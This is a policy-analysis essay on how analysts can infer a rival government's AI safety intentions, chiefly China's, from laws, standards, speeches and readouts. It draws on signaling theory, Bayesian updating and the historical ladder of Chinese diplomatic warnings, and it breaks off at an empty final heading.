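# Inferring a rival government's AI safety intentions from official documents

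## What is being inferred, and from which documents

Governments that negotiate over AI safety have to judge a rival's intentions mostly from what it makes public, such as laws, plans, technical standards, speeches and readouts, which are a government's own accounts of its meetings with other governments. They rarely see the arguments that produced those texts. Analysts work back from the published wording to the plans behind it. They want to know whether the people in charge take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and what they would do about them. These dangers range from help with biological weapons to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

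The problem became practical in 2026, when the United States and China opened official talks on AI risk. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September Washington proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Within days, the two presidents had agreed on a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

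Much of the American argument about slowing AI down rests on a reading of Chinese intentions. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't because it would need China to slow down too, and China won't. The claim that China won't is a prediction about how Beijing would act in a situation that has never arisen, and Thompson kept hearing it from people who had just told him they were not China experts.

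### Four questions

An intention is what a government plans to do, or would do under stated conditions. The phrase "AI safety intentions" covers four questions, and a government can earn a yes on one and a no on the next:

- Does the leadership believe the risk is serious?
- Would it restrict its own developers?
- Would it sign a binding agreement?
- Would it keep one?

The best evidence of leaders' beliefs is what they tell their own officials, because they usually want something from the foreigners they address. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, did not treat the signature as proof of belief. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they worried about being excluded from international rule-making,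 so they had a reason to sign whatever they thought of the risk.

The best evidence of restraint is binding rules and the record of enforcing them. Beijing regulates its AI companies heavily, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the main purpose of those rules has been to control politically sensitive content. They also judge that China still gives development more weight than risk. The rules are good evidence that the Party can and will constrain its companies, but they don't show whether it would do so over dangers unrelated to what citizens read.

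A government's decision to sign a treaty depends as much on what it expects of its rival as on how dangerous it thinks AI is. It might think the danger grave and still refuse because it expects the other side to cheat, or think the danger slight and sign to slow a competitor down. Lim and Kok describe Beijing as professing concern for safety while objecting to measures that could stop it from catching up. That position is consistent, and it is a bad sign for any treaty that would freeze the present gap.

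Published documents are least useful for judging whether a government would keep an agreement, since a government that planned to cheat would publish much the same words as one that planned to comply. Past conduct is better evidence. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. That is a single episode under a different leadership, but it bears on whether Chinese officials would answer a call in a crisis.

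### Capability, and whose intention

Readers often confuse texts about a government's intentions with texts about its capability, or what it is able to do. The call in China's current five-year plan to "actively develop public cloud services" is evidence of intention. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, pairs it with evidence of capability, a Chinese think tank's estimate that cloud utilization is about 28 percent in China, against roughly 60 percent in the United States.

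The distinction between intention and ability matters especially for safety measures. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding list of risks and remedies. Its drafters proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer note that China's system for testing advanced models lags behind the American one. If Chinese regulators later fail to stop a dangerous model, an outside observer will struggle to tell whether they were unwilling to stop it or lacked the tests to recognize the danger.

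"China" is also too broad a subject for most claims about intention. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan classes this as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership. In October 2023 Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which was significant because the call now came from the country's leader.

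In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, lists statements by Xi, a vice-premier, an ambassador, the foreign ministry and several individual scholars. The memo presents them all as signals from China, in the same kind of bullet point. The scholars are worth quoting because, by Sheehan's account, senior academics have more say in China's AI policy than company executives do. But their statements don't commit the state to anything, and by late 2026 official views visibly differed from those of experts outside government. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found official pushback against calls for a slowdown, while Chinese technology and policy circles were skeptical without rejecting the idea.

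A leader's view also does not determine what the bureaucracy will do. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) recommend starting with Xi's speeches, which are an authoritative source, meaning one known to represent the leadership's views. They add that Xi takes no direct part in day-to-day policymaking, which many actors compete to influence.

### Kinds of document and their readers

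Officials write with a particular audience in mind, and an analyst who misidentifies that audience will usually misread the document. The main kinds of text differ roughly as follows.

| Kind of document | Main readers | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Ministries, courts, companies | Data Security Law (2021) |
| Rule or draft rule | Companies under the regulator; for a draft, also critics and other ministries | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
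| Plan or Party decision | Ministries, local officials, state bodies | Five-year plan |
| Technical standard | Engineers, compliance staff, testing bodies | Safety requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Leader's speech | Whoever is in the room, then the public | Xi to the Politburo on AI (2018) |
| Party newspaper | Party members and officials | *People's Daily* commentary |
| Readout | Both publics and the other government | Accounts of the November 2026 summit |
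| Expert paper | Regulators and fellow specialists | Scholars' draft AI law (2024) |

A Party decision is an instruction to the state. On July 18, 2024, the Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The next day, the Party group that runs the legislature's standing committee met to study the resolution, called it a "programmatic document" and told staff to start on its tasks, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Two Party publishing houses then compiled a question-and-answer book to help people carry it out. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has translated part of the book as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. Because officials are told to study and carry out such a resolution, outsiders can learn a good deal from it about what the leadership wants them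 to do.

Plans also reach readers they were not written for. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the State Council's 2017 AI plan as mostly a wish list, vague and broad, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release.

Standards are useful sources because they are dull. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft China's 2025 standard on generative AI. Under the standard, providers should reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and make sure that at least 90 percent of sampled model outputs are free of 31 listed risks. The text is available in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology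 (CSET). CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts amid fierce competition. Such standards are nominally voluntary, but in practice companies must file their models with the internet regulator before launch and meet its standards, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language.

Expert papers should be discounted the most as evidence of what a government intends. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers compare four texts: an account of a State Council meeting, a vice-minister's remarks, a white paper from a ministry's research institute, and a journal article by a professor and a master's student. The two government texts were about growth and productivity. The alarm about American hegemony came from the professor and the student. Their view may well be common in Beijing, but the article alone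 isn't enough to show that.

The intended reader is sometimes disputed. Sheehan and Singer ask whether Framework 2.0 was written for foreigners or for Chinese officials. A text for foreigners would be part of China's diplomacy, while one for officials would more likely reflect real thinking and preview real rules. The drafters issued an English translation and cited Xi's global initiative, which suggests a foreign audience. But the regulator released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led to a plan for domestic standards within four months, and ten days after the second, the same committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic. The follow-up work supports their conclusion better than the launch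 date does, since a date can be chosen for many reasons.

### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and unforeseen failures, while security concerns deliberate attack or abuse. In the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's July 2024 resolution, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenums Resolution on Reforms* (2024) renders the same clause as "Will set up AI security supervision system". A reader of the official version might picture inspectors testing models for dangerous failures, while a reader of Bloomberg's might picture a defense against hackers and spies.

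A dictionary can't settle what the clause means, so Sheehan looked at where it appears. It is in a passage on public emergencies, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while the management of generative AI is covered in a separate section on cyberspace. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety, not chatbot content. His argument is good, but the clause shares its sentence with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity, which counts against his reading.

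Even a correct translation can mislead. The Chinese drafters of the 2025 standard used "security" in its English title, but CSET's translators changed the word to "safety" because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. Those problems include political ones, and the China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values" head the list of 31 risks. An American reader may take "AI safety" to mean preventing loss of control when the Chinese official is thinking of what a chatbot says about Taiwan.

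*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study that mapped which words occur together in American, European and Chinese AI policy, goes further and treats *anquan* as in practice a synonym for social order. That is too strong a rule for reading individual texts, since Framework 2.0 also applies the word to weapons and loss of control. CSET's translator of a draft AI law written by scholars chose how to render the word case by case, and analysts generally have to do the same. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that the Chinese phrase often translated as "artificial general intelligence" can also mean just "general artificial intelligence", without the English term's connotations.

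### What would count as a fair test

Plausible readings are easy to produce after the event. To test a method, an analyst has to write down a forecast before the outcome is known, define the outcome so that two people would agree on whether it happened, and compare the result with the base rate, which is how often such outcomes happen anyway.

In August 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create a body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded the year before. By June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was describing a Chinese safety institute that leading AI thinkers had built. This comes close to a successful prediction. Sheehan wrote early enough, but he gave no probability or deadline, and one can argue over whether a body that scholars put together matches what he described. Several countries were also setting up such institutes at the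 time, so someone who had never read a Chinese document might have guessed right.

China's AI law is a clearer example, because submitting a draft to the legislature is a definite event with a deadline. The State Council listed a draft for submission in its legislative work plans for both 2023 and 2024. It was not submitted in either year, so anyone who read the listing as a promise was wrong both times. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that by April 2025 the law had become a lower priority than economic troubles.

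How badly that reflects on the reader depends on how many listed bills reach the legislature on time. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent do. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Someone who reads nothing and gives every listed bill a 40 percent chance will average 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A specialist's reading adds something only if the specialist scores below 0.24 on the same bills. Raw accuracy is an even worse guide. If a policy changes in only one year out of twenty, predicting "no change" every year is right 95 percent of the time but useless to a negotiator.

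### Reading in the other direction

In most of the published work, Western analysts read Chinese texts. Chinese analysts studying Washington face the same four questions but have different material. Deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules, whereas the United States has open hearings and public comment files, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes. Chinese analysts therefore have more evidence, but also more speakers to rank.

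Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Party-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American slowdown debate wanted to contain China. The Americans were the Speaker of the House, the Treasury Secretary and the chief executives of private companies. Treating them as one actor is a mistake, and MIRI's memo makes the same mistake about China. The experts' view did have some basis, since Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had written in his own call for a slowdown that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

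Beijing would find it no easier to tell whether Washington would sign an agreement. On November 11, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. Eight days later in Shenzhen, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's "security risks" and keep the technology under human control. Trump objected to global regulation, but he could still accept a bilateral deal.

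## How far a statement should change an estimate

Xi's appeal in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, because a Chinese leader with no plan to restrain a single company might well have said the same thing. For any statement, an analyst has to ask how likely a government would be to make it if it had the intention in question, and how likely if it didn't. The more these two likelihoods differ, the more the statement should change the analyst's estimate. Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have studied what makes them differ.

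### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence into signals and indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. A signal is a statement or act meant to influence what others believe about the sender. An index is evidence that a government cannot easily fake, because it is closely connected to the government's real abilities or plans. Snyder, a colleague of Jervis at Columbia University, writes in the profile *Robert Jervis* that scholars now commonly call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals". The newer terms match only loosely, because a government sends a costly signal on purpose but may have preferred to keep an index secret.

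Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, takes an example from Soviet sources on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on October 22, but this did not immediately convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report, with two other alarming pieces of intelligence, just before he decided to write his letter of October 26 proposing a peaceful settlement. Quek counts the hospital order as a signal. It would have been informative even if Washington had never meant Moscow to see it, because a country that expects to fight needs hospital beds.

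AI policy leaves similar traces. A ministry that intends to test models for dangerous abilities has to recruit engineers and rent computing time. The job advertisements and purchase notices are written for applicants and suppliers, and faking them on a large scale would cost nearly as much as building the laboratory. They are still a better guide to what the ministry will be able to do than to how it will respond if a model fails its tests. Jervis also studied how governments manipulate indices, so an analyst can't assume that a routine document wasn't written to mislead.

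### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk, meaning a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty, can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how informative it is depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener overlap.

"Strategic Information Transmission" gives a standard example that can be adapted to this case. Suppose a government's true willingness to restrict its AI developers lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the outset. The rival wants an accurate estimate, while the government wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, *b*, and both sides know this. If *b* is 0.1, the rival can believe at most two messages, "low" and "high", with the border between them at 0.3. It should guess 0.15, the middle of the lower range, if it hears "low", and 0.65 if it hears "high".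 A government at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those guesses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Governments below the border do better by sending "low", and those above it by sending "high". If there were more than two messages, too many governments would overstate their willingness for the rival to believe them.

In general, *N* different messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.01, up to seven messages can be credible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, there can be only one, so the rival should ignore whatever it hears.

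Washington and Beijing would both lose if terrorists used an AI model to make a pathogen, but they compete over who leads in AI. By this reasoning, either government's statements to the other about which incidents it wants to hear about deserve more belief than its statements about its readiness to slow down. By the same reasoning, vagueness isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because a government that is only partly trusted can be believed only when it speaks in broad categories, even if it is sincere.

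This is difficult to apply to real documents because the rival has to know *b*. Analysts who disagree about Chinese statements often disagree about how much Beijing gains if foreigners overestimate its caution, which is *b* in this case. A published text also has several audiences, and the government may want each of them to believe something different.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) gives another reason why statements can be informative even when making them has no obvious downside. A threat over an important security matter may damage the rest of the relationship, so a state that doesn't much care about the matter has a reason not to make one. The argument fits refusals better than pledges, because Chinese officials risk souring other business with Washington when they push back against calls for an AI slowdown, but not when they praise safety.

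### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is a statement or act that a government without the stated intention would lose too much by imitating. Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of sending one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word, or sink costs, by paying upfront for something like a troop mobilization, whatever happens afterwards.

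Fearon modeled both kinds of signal as games. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, leaders never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply in every real crisis, but he did not explain why.

The penalty that ties a leader's hands is usually an audience cost, the political damage at home from breaking a public commitment. Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter in practice. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

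China's statements raise a further doubt because its leaders face no competitive elections and censor the press. Slantchev summarizes the usual view that open political competition makes democratic leaders better able to signal what they want. A preprint, *Knowing Intentions* (2024), defends that advantage and offers an explanation for why ordinary citizens may not notice it. Quek, however, lists several studies that find audience costs in authoritarian states too. In one, from 2013, Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests, as it did after the 1999 embassy bombing, because such protests are risky to permit and damaging to suppress.

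Weiss's mechanism probably doesn't help with AI, because it is hard to imagine the crowds that protested a bombed embassy gathering over the state's failure to restrain Alibaba. If anyone in China could make it politically difficult for a leader to drop an AI safety promise, it would be officials who had already organized their work around it. This is a reason to give more weight to a Central Committee resolution that officials are told to study than to a speech abroad.

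American promises have a similar weakness. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. However, they also cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of such punishment, known as audience costs, made assurances credible. For AI, then, the subject of a promise may matter as much as the type of government that makes it.

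Treaties and international bodies can also make it harder for a government to reverse course. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) treats them as both commitments and costly signals. The Bletchley Declaration was weak on both counts because it set no new requirements.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in whether the sender bears the cost up front and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek pointed out that these two properties allow four combinations, and named the two missing from Fearon's account. CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied all four to AI.

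| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word save the sender anything? | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models; votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
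| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can understand |

Some entries in the last column are not good signals of an intention to restrict developers. China already makes companies register their models, which burdens them, but a government interested only in censorship would impose the same requirement. Testing facilities are also ambiguous evidence, because a state that wants better models needs to measure them too. Before counting a measure as evidence, even a burdensome one, an analyst has to ask whether governments with other aims would also have adopted it.

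Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. For three of the four kinds, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did, while a high cost made it much more credible. For the fourth kind, reducible costs, even a low cost made the threat more credible.

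That result helps with a puzzle Jervis raised. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy tried to show resolve with measures that were cheap and did little for the American military position, including a civil defense program and plans for fallout shelters. Quek's answer is that shelters reduce the harm a war would do to the side that built them, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

Quek's participants judged threats between imaginary countries, with none of the usual background. He cites another study in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody in these experiments judged a promise of restraint, and the ratings measure what people find convincing, which may not predict behavior.

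CSET's cautions are mostly about misreading signals. Some signals are unintentional, and companies may think about costs differently from governments, which matters because private firms do most of the innovating in AI. A signal can also harm its sender in unplanned ways. By promoting "democratic AI", the United States risked a breach with partners that don't share its principles and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy. Openness makes a government easier to believe, but it can conflict with privacy and security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends including costly signals in exercises with allies and competitors, so that officials learn how the other side reads them before a crisis.

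### Reassurance

Most of this theory began as the study of threats, in which a government wants its rival to believe it will fight. A government seeking an AI agreement instead needs its rival to believe it won't take advantage, a problem Andrew Kydd studied in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

In Kydd's model, each government knows its own motives but not the other's. A government is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Before the main bargain, either government can make a smaller concession that leaves it vulnerable. The concession reassures the other side if it is large enough that an untrustworthy government would not make it just for the chance to cheat later, but small enough that a trustworthy one would risk it. Kydd's best-known example is the series of concessions by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

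A concession is good evidence that a government is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy one would be unwilling to make it. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to a trustworthy government and 6 to an untrustworthy one. A concession that means giving up 8 units distinguishes them, because only the trustworthy government would make it. If being believed is worth 20 to the untrustworthy government, no concession can distinguish them, because it would make any concession the trustworthy one would.

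Patell and Guest think powerful AI could create the second situation. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI lead to threaten their survival. An aggressive America would gain more from keeping its rivals calm than a restrained one would, because it would later dominate them. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost, wait, and then attack. A government that planned to race ahead while its rival slowed down would have much the same motive to make sacrifices to reassure that rival.

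They add that a penalty which looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions also change, as do the people who hold office, so even an accurate reading of today's government may not hold for the next one. They find reducible costs more promising. For instance, the United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, although they concede that such arrangements are largely untried and might have to be enormous.

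Patell and Guest's hardest case assumes that everyone is certain America will get a decisive lead, but rivals are unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether America is on course for it, and whether America would abuse it. Under that uncertainty, a modest signal may be enough to keep them from acting on their fears. Patell and Guest treat diplomatic statements as signals of this kind, noisy but "not valueless".

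### What moved the White House over Berlin

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied which signals the US government heeded during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to West Berlin. They digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents. They took private Soviet statements from once-classified State Department telegrams, and public ones from a US government service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. They used White House papers to gauge how worried American officials were, and *New York Times* reports to identify hostile acts, such as the building of the Berlin Wall or the detention of military convoys.

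People read a sample of the documents and marked whether each passage expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or showed that its writer perceived one. A statistical model trained on that sample classified the rest. Katagiri and Min could then compare Soviet statements and actions, week by week, with the number of White House documents that expressed concern.

Katagiri and Min found that acts had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. The usual theory predicts that public statements should have the largest effect and private ones the smallest, because public statements are harder for a leader to back out of. Katagiri and Min attribute the weak effect of public statements to noise, since Soviet officials made a great many of them to several audiences at once, and these varied more than their private messages did. In an April 2018 draft, they estimated that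 a private threat from a senior Soviet official had roughly half the effect of a hostile act, and that the effect of public statements was too small to distinguish from zero.

This evidence is discouraging for anyone who works from published text, but it comes from one crisis and concerns threats. It also shows only what persuaded the White House, which could have been persuaded of something false. Katagiri and Min's draft includes an example of an expensive act that was misread. In October 1973 the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve during the Yom Kippur War. Soviet leaders were perplexed, and many concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate.

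Readers within one government may find different evidence persuasive. Yarhi-Milo argues that individual biases and organizations' interests and habits shape which indicators people find credible, so a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies will tend to differ. An analyst who writes down how much weight each piece of evidence deserves at least makes these differences easier to spot.

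### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine an earlier estimate with new evidence. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

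In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government would restrict its own AI developers if testers found a serious danger. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Then a leader gives a speech on AI safety. The analyst thinks the chance of such a speech is 0.9 if the government would restrict its developers and 0.7 if it would not, because safety is a popular theme at summits. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to about 0.55, which is a probability of about 36 percent.

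Suppose instead that the government does something costly, such as halting the release of a profitable model that is politically harmless but failed a safety test. The analyst puts the chance of that at 0.4 if the government has the intention and 0.05 if it doesn't. The ratio of 8 raises the estimate from 30 percent to about 77 percent.

| Evidence, starting from 30% | Chance if it would restrict | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
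|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 36% |
| No safety speech | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 13% |
| A costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |

When nearly every government makes a certain kind of statement, an analyst learns little from hearing it but can learn a good deal from its absence. For example, an analyst would have more reason to revise an estimate if a leader stopped mentioning AI safety than if the leader mentioned it again.

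This arithmetic most often goes wrong when statements are repeated. An analyst can multiply the odds for each statement only if the statements are independent, meaning that once the analyst has assumed the government does or doesn't have the intention, hearing one statement makes the next no more or less likely. Suppose ten officials give safety speeches that all repeat one approved line. After the first speech, the other nine were almost certain to follow whether or not the government would restrict anyone, so each has a ratio of 1 and the estimate should stay at 36 percent. If the analyst instead multiplied the odds by 1.29 for every speech, the combined ratio would be about 12.3 and the estimate would reach 84 percent, higher than after the costly act.

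Real cases usually fall between the two, though much closer to the second. If each of the nine repeats carries a ratio of 1.02, the estimate ends near 40 percent. Anyone counting the entries in a list of Chinese safety statements, such as MIRI's, should check how many repeat the same text. Some repetition is informative, as when Xi himself adopted the expert committee's wording about human control in 2023, but the next ambassador to use that wording added very little evidence.

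An analyst can also double-count acts. A draft rule, the standard that implements it and the first company's filing under it may all follow from one decision. Unless some official could have stopped the process along the way, the three acts are roughly one piece of evidence.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows these probabilities, because nobody has a list of governments sorted by whether they would restrict their AI companies, from which to count how often each kind gives speeches. An analyst who already trusts Beijing can choose figures that justify trusting it, and a negotiator who sees "77 percent" in a briefing may mistake it for a measurement.

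All of that is true, but an analyst who calls a new rule "a promising sign" has made the same guesses without showing them. Writing them down lets other people find the one they disagree with. Suppose the costly act was a new law on testing models, and two skeptics dispute the 77 percent. The first accepts the starting estimate but thinks a government interested only in political control might well pass such a law. She raises the probability that it would from 0.05 to 0.2, which gives her 46 percent. The second accepts the ratio of 8 but lowers the starting estimate to 10 percent, which gives him 47 percent. Their estimates are nearly the same, but different evidence would change them. She would look for regulators using the law against a dangerous model that was politically harmless. He might be persuaded by additional costly acts of any kind, provided they came from separate decisions.

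A harder problem, which writing the numbers down doesn't solve, is that the government under study can read the analysis and adapt to it. If Beijing learned that Washington treated a testing law as proof of good intentions, a Chinese government with no such intentions would become more likely to pass one, and the 0.05 would rise. If it reached 0.4, Washington could learn nothing from the law. In Fearon's model the same figure is zero, because nobody bluffs, so a single signal settles the question. Actual signals fall between these two cases, and analysts who publish a list of the acts they trust should expect those acts to become less reliable as evidence.

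Estimates of a rival government's AI safety intentions are hard to score, because a claim about what it would do if testers found a serious danger may never be checked.

The method is probably most useful for checking which conclusions hold when the guesses change. If the starting estimate is anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and the chance of a costly act by an unwilling government is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the estimate after the costly act can be anywhere from 18 to 77 percent, which is too wide to base a treaty on. Over the same range of starting estimates, the single speech never adds more than six percentage points.

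## How expert analysts read official wording

When an analyst applies Bayes' rule to a new speech or editorial, the best guide to the probabilities is usually a record of what the same government published in the past and what it did next. American specialists have kept such records on China and the Soviet Union since the 1940s, mostly to find out whether a war was coming.

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) was the American office that monitored foreign radio and newspapers. In the CIA's *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), one of its analysts explained why it helps to keep files of past statements. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued a "serious warning" about an American plane that it accused of entering Chinese airspace. It was the 496th such warning since 1958, and China had not retaliated after any of the others, so there was no reason to expect it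 to retaliate this time. In December 1978 the files showed that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that Beijing had last used in 1962, when it invaded India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. Without the files, an analyst would have had little reason to treat the 1978 warnings as more serious than the one in 1971.

### The ladder of Chinese warnings

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, describe how Beijing grades its public warnings. The warnings rise in severity on three parallel scales, and an analyst tracks how far a dispute has escalated on each.

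| Rank | Leaders' statements | Official protests | *People's Daily* comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice-premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Third | Central Committee department chief or minister | Statement by the foreign ministry spokesman | Observer article |
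| Lowest | Provincial party chief or governor | Remark at a foreign ministry press briefing | Comment that is only partly authoritative |

Outsiders can easily miss the differences between these forms. Editors of the *People's Daily* publish a "commentator article" in the name of the newspaper and therefore of the Party's Central Committee. A signed article in the same issue may be much fiercer but have no place on the ladder. Comment from Xinhua, the state news agency, counts only if it is marked as authorized. Analysts should treat foreign journalists' reports of a leader's words more cautiously than the version in Chinese media, which officials have checked.

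Chinese officials also grade the wording of their warnings by severity. Near the mild end, they accuse the other side of "playing with fire". As the warnings become more severe, they write that China has shown great restraint that nobody should mistake for weakness, then that it "cannot stand idly by", and then that its "forbearance has limits". After that, they promise the other side "the punishment it deserves" and tell it not to complain later that it had no warning. At the most severe level, they announce that China has been "forced to counterattack". Minor commentators use many of the same phrases, so Godwin and Miller advise analysts to look at who is speaking before they look at the words.

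China's public complaints against Vietnam escalated in stages in 1978. In July, local officials in two border provinces protested about incidents on the frontier. A vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August, and by late October the foreign ministry was protesting in its own name. On November 7 the ministry used the language of restraint for the first time. Three days later the *People's Daily* ran its first editorial on the border and told Hanoi "not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings". Godwin and Miller read this as an implicit public warning that Beijing was prepared to use force. An editorial on December 25 threatened punishment and advised Hanoi not to complain later, which they take as the sign that Beijing had decided on the invasion it began 54 days later.

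Both editorials were about the border, but Godwin and Miller think Beijing raised the dispute to put pressure on Vietnam over Cambodia. The timing supports their interpretation. The November editorial came just after Vietnam signed a security alliance with the Soviet Union, and the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia, a Chinese ally. Anyone who took the stated grievance at face value would have concluded, probably wrongly, that Hanoi could avoid a war by keeping its border guards on its own side of the border.

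Chinese warnings escalated in much the same way before the 1962 war with India, although the *People's Daily* used "observer" articles where it later used commentator articles. These formats change over time, so analysts have to keep relearning how they rank. The "editorial department article", once the most authoritative form, has disappeared.

### How often the warnings came true

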